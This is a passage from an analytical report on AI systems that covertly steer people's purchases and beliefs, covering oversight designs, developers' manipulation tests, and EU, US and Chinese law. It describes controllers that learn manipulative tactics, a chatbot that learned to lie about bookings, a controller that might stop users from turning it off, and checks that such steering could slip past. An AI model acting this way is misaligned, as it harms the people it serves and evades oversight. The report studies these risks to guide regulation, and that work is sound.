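An off switch should give people the neutral version of the service, not a worse one, and the controller must have no influence over whether people find or use the switch. Otherwise, a controller that receives no reward from people who turn it off could learn to prevent them from doing so. Even a good switch does little for people who never notice the steering, so a cautious operator would keep steering off until people opt in, at least for purchases and political content.

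### Three proposed designs and how far anyone has tested them

Basir (2025), in *The Social Responsibility Stack*, treats oversight itself as a closed loop. The design has six layers. They turn values into measurable limits, map who could be harmed, build in safeguards, watch how users respond, audit the running system, and give a governance board the power to change or suspend it. The system must stay within four limits:

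D ≤ τ_D, A ≥ τ_A, C ≤ τ_C, E ≥ τ_E.

*D* measures how far the system's treatment of different groups has drifted, *A* measures users' autonomy, *C* measures the mental effort the system demands, and *E* measures how clear people find its explanations. The board sets each threshold τ, and crossing one triggers a response, such as more human review or a return to an earlier version.

Deciding the thresholds and responses in advance is sensible, but these measures could easily miss covert steering. One of Basir's formulas for autonomy is

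A = 1 − (forced actions + irreversible steps) / total user actions.

In the choice between two squares, nobody forces people to click and they can switch squares whenever they like, so *A* is 1, a perfect score, even though the experiment's purpose was covert steering. Li and Yin's altered explanations might also pass the clarity test. Adding a limit on the difference between steered people and a holdout group would address much of this problem.

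Basir also proposes choosing the smallest intervention that brings the system back within its limits. That requires another model to predict how people will respond to each intervention, and this model has its own blind spots. The paper illustrates the design with hospital triage, self-driving vehicles and public benefits, but leaves building and evaluating it to future work.

Santilli, Alipour and Tourchi Moghaddam built a prototype that nudges people to save energy at home (*Designing Adaptive Digital Nudging Systems with LLM-Driven Reasoning*, 2026). Language models classify the user's way of thinking, readiness to change and attention, then choose a strategy and write a message. In the design, a separate ethics module checks every message before the user sees it.

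Thirteen software architects studied a diagram, a list of requirements and the reasons for the main decisions, and rated the design 4.62 out of 5. Their approval is evidence that the design is clear and looks feasible to professionals, but not that it protects anyone. One architect said, "I like that ethics is not inside the nudge generator," but the prototype's ethics module works by adding instructions to the language models' prompts, including the prompt of the model that writes the nudges. A model that does not follow those instructions could still produce a manipulative message.

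Fifteen people then tried the prototype for 20 to 30 minutes each, with no comparison group. They rated the nudges 4.73 out of 5. Software that reads facial expressions estimated the probability that they looked happy at 0.00017 before a nudge and 0.0005 after it. Santilli and colleagues take this as a sign that people did not find the nudges manipulative, but both numbers are practically zero, and people can enjoy being misled. The trial checked that the ethics module did not block acceptable nudges. The more important test would be to give it manipulative nudges and count how many it fails to block.

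The third proposal concerns systems that estimate a person's changing state, such as how tired or receptive they are, and time interventions to match. Biswas, Gupta and Mukherjee (2026), in *You Are in Control of Your State*, argue that such a system must keep signs of engagement, like clicks and time spent, structurally separate from signs of welfare, like progress towards long-term goals. Their reason is that a system that detects when someone is easiest to influence can use that information to help them or to extract engagement.

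Measuring engagement and welfare separately would let an inspector see when engagement rises and welfare doesn't. It wouldn't by itself stop a sales controller from using the estimate of a person's state. To prevent that, the operator would have to deny the controller access to the estimate and the signals behind it, then check whether the controller still targets tired people. Biswas and colleagues predict that a state-aware system could pursue welfare with a limited loss of engagement, but they haven't tested this. Their paper draws on a platform with more than 200,000 users and reports only general impressions from it. Two of its three authors hold equity in the company that runs the platform.

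### What AI developers' policies cover

Developers of general-purpose models have begun to test for manipulation as a risk. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version of 17 April 2026) sets an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, in ways that could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale.

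The company runs early-warning tests before it first releases a new frontier model. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must assess the remaining risk and write a safety case, which is a structured argument that release is acceptable. An internal body must approve the safety case. When judging the remaining risk, the company may consider whether competitors already offer equally capable models with weaker safeguards, so one careless developer could lower the standard for others. If the company hasn't dealt with a serious risk that a model poses to the public, it aims to share relevant information with the authorities.

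This policy is about people misusing a model to cause large-scale harm. A shop that uses the same model to sell more warranties would probably fall far below the threshold, even if it steered millions of customers.

Akbulut and colleagues describe the method behind the manipulation results that Google published for Gemini 3 Pro. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The topics were public policy, investment and health supplements. Some people talked to one of two versions of the chatbot, and a comparison group read cards that argued for one side. The researchers recorded whether people's beliefs had changed and whether they would act on them, for instance by giving up part of a bonus. Afterwards, they told everyone what had been fictitious.

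The chatbot was most effective on investment and least effective on health. On one health measure, the version without manipulative instructions did worse than the cards. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a test in one country or on one subject does little to predict results in another. Simulated conversations contained more manipulative cues than real ones, which is another reason not to rely on simulated people.

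This is a much stronger test than reading transcripts because it measures what happens to people. But the researchers gave the model its goal in a prompt and did not connect the model to a predictor trained on belief changes, which a customer could do after release. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that adding such a predictor could make some models noticeably more persuasive, so a firm that builds a combined system has to run its own test rather than rely on the developer's.

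Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has a chapter on harmful manipulation that includes testing by independent outsiders. Its chapter on safeguards against misuse has sections on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological and similar weapons, but none on manipulation. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) also lists harmful manipulation among the dangerous capabilities the company assesses. Akbulut and colleagues note that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have also referred to manipulation or related ideas in public documents.

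### What outsiders can check

Independent testing of models is growing, but developers largely decide how much weight to give the results. According to the outside review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the framework still depends on the company's own judgement and gives outsiders few ways to hold it to account. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, has published a public-domain safety framework that includes independent external evaluators in monitoring after a model's release.

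Outsiders can test a model once they have access to it. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* contains 78 reports on models from different developers, covering topics such as help with biological weapons and cheating by AI agents. The company keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them. But testing a model alone can't show how a particular shop or video app steers its users, because that depends on the operator's objective, its predictor and its records of those users.

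To examine such a system properly, an auditor must be able to run the controller and predictor together, see both the rejected and the chosen options, and calculate the holdout group's results from the raw data. An operator that supplies only a summary can choose the neutral version, outcome and period that suit it best.

An off switch would also let researchers measure the effects of steering without relying on the operator's goodwill. They could recruit volunteers, ask a random half to turn steering off, and later compare the two halves' purchases, beliefs or regrets. Detecting a rise from 50% to 52% would again take about 9,800 people in each half. If only half of those asked to turn steering off did so, the measured difference would shrink to one point, and the study would need about 39,000 people in each half.

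## What the law forbids and requires

An operator that keeps a holdout group or offers an off switch usually does so by choice. The law mostly deals with steering indirectly, through rules on AI, online platforms, consumer protection and personal data. The European Union has the most detailed rules, including two bans that come close to describing a harmful controller.

### The two bans in the EU's AI Act

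Point (a) of Article 5 of the AI Act bans manipulation, and point (b) bans the exploitation of vulnerable people. Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Each has several elements, and a system breaks the ban only if all of them are present, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Prohibited practices*.

| Element | Point (a) | Point (b) |
|---|---|---|
| What the system does | Uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
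| Distortion of behaviour | Appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they would not otherwise have made | Materially distorts what people do |
| Harm | Causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | The same |

Point (b) applies whatever technique the system uses. Even an honest message can violate it if the system exploits, say, a customer's dementia and significant harm is likely to follow.

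Distortion of behaviour is hard to prove for one person, but point (a) also covers groups, and comparing the affected group with a holdout group could provide the evidence.

The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. The Act sets no threshold for a significant financial loss. The requirement that harm be significant probably excludes most everyday steering. For example, the controller that hid rewards in the choice between two squares was plainly designed to distort people's behaviour, but losing a few cents is not significant harm.

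Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. *Chapter II*, a guide on an independent website about the Act, notes that Article 5 binds providers and deployers equally, and that consent doesn't make a banned practice lawful. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name, while a deployer uses one under its own authority. One firm can be both, as the law firm Paul, Weiss explains in *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*.

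### When nobody intended the harm

A controller can learn a harmful tactic that nobody asked for, so it matters whether the bans require intent. Lawyers have drawn opposite conclusions from the Commission's February 2025 guidelines, which don't bind courts. According to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), a technique that exploits people's biases is banned only if the provider or deployer intends to cause significant harm. But according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban on manipulative techniques applies even when nobody intends to manipulate.

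The Act's wording supports the second reading. Point (a) covers systems with the "objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour, and the word "effect" would add little if intent were always necessary. Recital 29, in the Act's explanatory introduction, says more directly that the provider or deployer need not have intended significant harm, as long as the harm results from the manipulative or exploitative practice. It exempts distortion that comes from outside the system and that the firms could not reasonably have foreseen. A tactic that a controller learned in training doesn't come from outside the system, so this exemption would not help a firm whose chatbot had learned to lie about bookings, like the one Williams and colleagues trained.

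A firm can still dispute the word "purposefully". If the system learned the tactic in training and no person chose it, the firm can argue that nobody used it on purpose. A regulator can answer that the firm purposefully trained the system to change behaviour and that the tactic served this purpose. Point (b) doesn't contain the word, so it is the safer basis for a regulator's case when the people affected are old, disabled or very poor.

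Recital 29 also protects common and legitimate commercial practices, such as advertising, if they comply with other laws. Whether a shop's controller breaks the AI Act may therefore depend on whether it breaks consumer law.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, left both bans in place. It delayed the Act's duties for high-risk systems and, as *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?* explains, raised the number of banned practices from eight to ten. The two new bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026, concern sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material. No regulator appears to have announced a fine under point (a) or (b), and the best-known European cases about manipulative design are based on a different law.

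### What online platforms must do

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) forbids online platforms from designing their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users or impairs their ability to decide freely. The ban doesn't apply to practices that consumer law or data-protection law already covers. Under the DSA, a platform is a service that publishes what its users supply, such as a social network or a marketplace, so a shop that sells only its own goods doesn't count.

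Platforms must also state the main parameters of their recommender systems. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer a feed that isn't based on profiling. In the notation used earlier, the controller for such a feed can't use the person's history, *h*. The platform could still steer people with a predictor of the whole audience, for example by ranking videos according to how long they keep the average viewer watching.

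The largest platforms have a broader duty under Articles 34 and 35 to assess the risks their systems create, including recommenders, and to take effective measures against those risks. This duty comes closer than the bans to examining the predictor and controller together, and the Commission has used it several times in 2026.

In February 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommender broke the Digital Services Act. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (European Commission, 2026) says the company disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night, and that its screen-time reminders were too easy to dismiss. A TikTok spokesperson called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to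 Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). In July the Commission issued preliminary findings on Meta, which are described in *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (Euronews, 2026).

On 6 November, in the case that matters most for controllers, the Commission accused TikTok of letting its "For You" feed draw people into "rabbit holes", long runs of similar videos about subjects such as sadness or body image. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, reports that officials chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules because the harm they alleged came from repetition. They want the company to base recommendations on what people explicitly ask for instead of on signals such as viewing time, which would change both the predictor's training data and the controller's objective.

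The officials analysed about 20,000 videos along with internal documents and data, and one of them said they had not needed the exact algorithm. A regulator can therefore build a case from a system's behaviour, although these officials could also demand documents, which outside researchers cannot do.

Isola (2026) shows in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* how weak a platform's own evidence can be. TikTok uses "dispersion" models to break up runs of similar videos that follow its rules but may do harm if someone watches many of them. Yet in its risk report, TikTok supports its rating of the remaining risk with figures on the removal of rule-breaking videos. Those figures don't measure whether someone still receives a run of videos on the same sad theme. TikTok also judges the user tools in the report by how many people adopt them, not by whether they work.

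TikTok had a comparison group of a kind. Martin cites a Bloomberg report on an internal review, according to which the company withheld from about 10% of its users changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. One of those users was a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. This doesn't establish that the missing changes caused his death, but it shows that a comparison group can put people at risk if the operator withholds a safeguard from them and leaves the steering on. For a holdout group, the operator should keep the safeguards and turn off the steering.

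All these findings are preliminary, and TikTok and Meta can contest them. The first final decision under the DSA was against X, in December 2025. The €120 million fine consisted of €45 million for a misleading blue checkmark, €40 million for obstructing researchers' access to data and €35 million for a poor archive of advertisements, according to EU Law Radar's *Commission Decision, X (formerly Twitter)*. The checkmark misled everyone in the same way, so the decision doesn't settle how the law treats an interface that adapts to each person.

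Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act places an enforceable duty on large platforms to give researchers access to data. Researchers can study a platform's public data, and those vetted by a national regulator can request internal data to investigate risks. Vetted researchers could request the results of a holdout test that a platform had already run, but the article doesn't let them make a platform run one.

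### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

Consumer law could fill some of the gaps that the DSA leaves. The EU's main rules are in the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November 2026, would replace that directive with a regulation. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on the proposal, and the rules would apply 12 months after they enter into force.

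Article 10 would forbid any trader with an online interface from using the interface's design to deceive or manipulate consumers. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that this would close the gap left by the Digital Services Act by covering ordinary shops as well as platforms. The Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. A list of practices forbidden in all circumstances would include false claims of low stock, and the Commission could extend the list without new legislation.

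The proposed Digital Fairness Act and the KIDS Act, a September proposal on children's safety online, both use the term "addictive design" in their binding provisions. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) identifies this as a first for EU legislation. The KIDS Act would stop platforms from relying only on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Article 17 of the Digital Fairness Act would require services to let adults turn off features that encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay.

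Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that this leaves too much of the work to users. The Commission considered turning such features off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting business models. In its consultation, 58% of the respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted people to opt in. People who answer consultations aren't typical of the public, so the figure is weak evidence of what most users want. She is more convincing on the practical worry that companies will turn the switch into another tiresome pop-up like the cookie banner.

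Another dispute is over who counts as vulnerable. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome a change that lets vulnerability arise from personal circumstances as well as from age or disability. They also approve of the proposal to treat continued use of a service as a commercial decision, which would bring a feed that sells nothing within consumer law. But the new test for vulnerability requires a misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Domínguez de Olazábal argues that exhaustion, loneliness and money worries can all change how people respond to commercial pressure. A nurse tired after a late shift would probably not meet the test, though a controller can find customers like her.

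The articles on personalisation are narrow too. The proposal would bar personalised prices likely to harm minors or vulnerable people, but only if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" whom it is dealing with. A controller can act on signs of vulnerability that nobody at the firm has looked at. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but according to the blog's analysis, the article on advertising doesn't include it.

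### The code for general-purpose models

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties under the AI Act, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes how they can meet those duties. The code names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must always assess, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It defines the risk as enabling the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. The definition gives weight to multi-turn conversations and to influence that people are unlikely to detect.

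This describes the political persuasion experiments quite well but hardly fits the late-night shop. Model size also limits what the code covers. Under the Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and a predictor with 0.6 billion parameters, like the one Oh and Gobet trained, would be far below that threshold.

### Unfairness, chatbots and jury trials in the United States

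The United States has no federal law like Article 5. Its broadest rule is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. A practice is unfair, whatever the intent behind it, if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

This suits steering better than the European ban does in one respect, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long held that a small harm to many people can be substantial. A controller that caused 200,000 unwanted warranty sales could meet that standard even if no customer lost much. People also can't reasonably avoid a tactic that they can't detect. The remedy is weak, though, because the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of section 5 alone. Amazon agreed in September 2025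 to pay $2.5 billion over how it signed people up for Prime and made it hard to cancel, but in that case the FTC was also relying on a specific law about online subscriptions.

States have added rules for particular products. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI if they might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Every three hours, operators must remind users they know are minors to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. New York has a similar law. Both laws exempt ordinary customer-service bots, and neither forbids operators from training a companion chatbot to keep people talking.

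New York also requires shops that set individual prices with personal data to display the sentence "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". This notice is better than most because it tells customers what the system did. But it covers only prices, so a shop that shows everyone the same price and chooses when to offer it to each customer doesn't have to disclose this.

Juries have gone further than legislators. In March 2026 a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their platforms, and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said that using them from childhood had damaged her mental health. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. The same week, a jury in New Mexico found that Meta had broken the state's consumer-protection law and set penalties of $375 million, in a case mainly about children's safety. Federal law largely shields platforms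 from liability for what their users post, so the Los Angeles case focused on design. Negligence requires only a failure to take reasonable care, not intent to harm. But a verdict binds only the parties, and a company can appeal.

### Rules on the model itself in China

China regulates recommendation algorithms more directly. Under rules in force since March 2022, providers may not set up algorithmic models that induce users to become addicted or spend too much, or use people's habits to charge them unreasonably different prices. They must let people turn off recommendations based on personal characteristics. Services able to shape public opinion or mobilise people must register their algorithms with the state.

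These rules apply to Kuaishou, whose engineers built the notification systems described at the beginning. Unlike the European bans, they let a regulator object to what a model is built to do before anyone has proved significant harm. They also serve political control by requiring providers to promote "mainstream" values, so the state limits some kinds of steering and orders others. The rules give people protection from companies but no say in what the models are built to do.

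### A shop that times its offers

The late-night shop, with its countdown offers to tired customers, shows how much these rules can leave uncovered. Suppose the shop and its two suppliers are all in the EU.

A false countdown is an easy case because the 2005 directive already forbids traders from pretending that an offer is about to end. If the countdown is real, a regulator has to show that the timing fell short of professional standards and was likely to distort customers' decisions. The directive also forbids a trader from exploiting a grave circumstance that impairs a customer's judgement, but only if the trader knows about it, so the shop can argue that it didn't know which customers were tired.

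The AI Act's bans would probably not apply. Tiredness isn't among the vulnerabilities the Act covers (age, disability, and social or economic situation), and regretted purchases of a few hundred pounds may not count as significant harm. The Digital Fairness Act's general ban on manipulative interfaces would help if it passes, since it would cover the shop whatever its business model.

The nurse's most useful right is the EU right to cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, which applies whether or not the shop manipulated her. Under data-protection law, she can also object to profiling for direct marketing, and the shop must then stop. She doesn't have to prove what the shop did to use either right, but she has to regret the purchase in time to cancel it and know about the profiling to object to it.

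### A chatbot selected for persuasion

Suppose a referendum campaign group uses a chatbot that sends whichever reply its predictor scores as most persuasive. Consumer law is of little use here because the group isn't selling anything. The EU's Digital Services Act covers the chatbot only if it is part of a platform or search engine.

Under the AI Act, the builder of a chatbot designed to persuade voters must make sure that people know they are talking to an AI, but doesn't have to tell them that the system selects replies to persuade them. The ban on manipulation could apply if the chatbot deceived voters and significant harm was likely, but harm from a changed vote is hard to measure.

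The Act also classes systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, which makes them subject to duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Under the July amendment, those duties start on 2 December 2027. They depend on the system's purpose, so they would not apply to a chatbot with the same design that argues about basic income when no vote is near.

In the United States, the campaign group would face even fewer limits. The FTC's authority covers commerce, and the Constitution strongly protects political speech. If the same chatbot sold investments, false claims about returns would be deceptive under section 5 of the FTC Act.

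### A public body that steers people towards saving energy

A public energy agency might use an AI system to choose the message and hour most likely to get each household to turn down its heating. The agency isn't a trader or a platform, so neither consumer law nor the DSA applies to it. Data-protection law does apply, so the agency needs a legal basis for using people's records. The AI Act also covers public bodies as deployers, but it doesn't require the agency to tell people how it is steering them if the steering does no significant harm.

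Yet of the three systems, this one could most easily break point (b). Suppose the controller is set to maximise energy savings, and it learns that old people on very low incomes respond most strongly to warnings about their bills. Some of them turn the heating down so far that they fall ill. The system has exploited age or poverty, changed behaviour and caused physical harm, and the agency's good intentions are no defence. The agency could reduce this risk by preventing the controller from pushing indoor temperatures below a safe level, and by checking which households' behaviour it changes most.

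### Where the supplier of the predictor escapes

The table shows the main EU rules for each firm or body when all three are separate.

| System | Predictor's supplier | Controller's builder | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | Data-protection law | AI Act bans | AI Act bans, consumer law and data-protection law |
| Referendum chatbot | Data-protection law; from December 2027, a duty to help the builder comply | AI Act bans and notice that it is an AI; high-risk duties from December 2027 | AI Act bans and data-protection law; high-risk duties from December 2027 |
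| Energy agency | Data-protection law | AI Act bans | AI Act bans, data-protection law and public law |

The Act is hardest to apply to the supplier. Its predictor is probably an AI system under the Act, because the definition includes systems that output predictions. But Article 5 forbids supplying a system that uses a manipulative technique or exploits vulnerable people, and a predictor that only returns probabilities does neither by itself. If a supplier markets forecasts of when people are easiest to persuade, a regulator could argue that it is selling part of a manipulative system. A supplier that sells the same forecasts without mentioning persuasion would have a good defence against that argument.

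Data-protection law governs how the supplier collects and uses personal records. If the supplier trained the predictor on properly anonymous data, even that law may do little to regulate how a client uses the forecasts.

People harmed by these systems might also be able to claim compensation under product liability law. A new EU directive, which covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and can make the maker of a defective component pay without proof of fault. It covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and loss of data. An old person who fell ill in a cold home might have a claim if she could show that the predictor was defective. The nurse would have no claim, because the directive doesn't cover money spent on things she didn't want.

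Under American law, the FTC can act against a supplier that gives others the means to deceive. It used this power in 2024 against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce detailed fake customer reviews. In December 2025, under new leadership, the agency set aside its order against the company because it found that the complaint did not establish a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation. A supplier of behaviour predictions therefore has little reason to expect a similar case soon.

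The AI Act has one duty written for suppliers of components, and it applies only when the finished system is high-risk. The supplier must agree in writing to give the system's builder the information and technical access the builder needs to comply with the Act. Tools released under a free and open-source licence are exempt unless they are general-purpose models. For example, a firm that released a specialised tool for predicting late-night shopping under such a licence would have no duty under this provision to disclose what it had learned about tired people.
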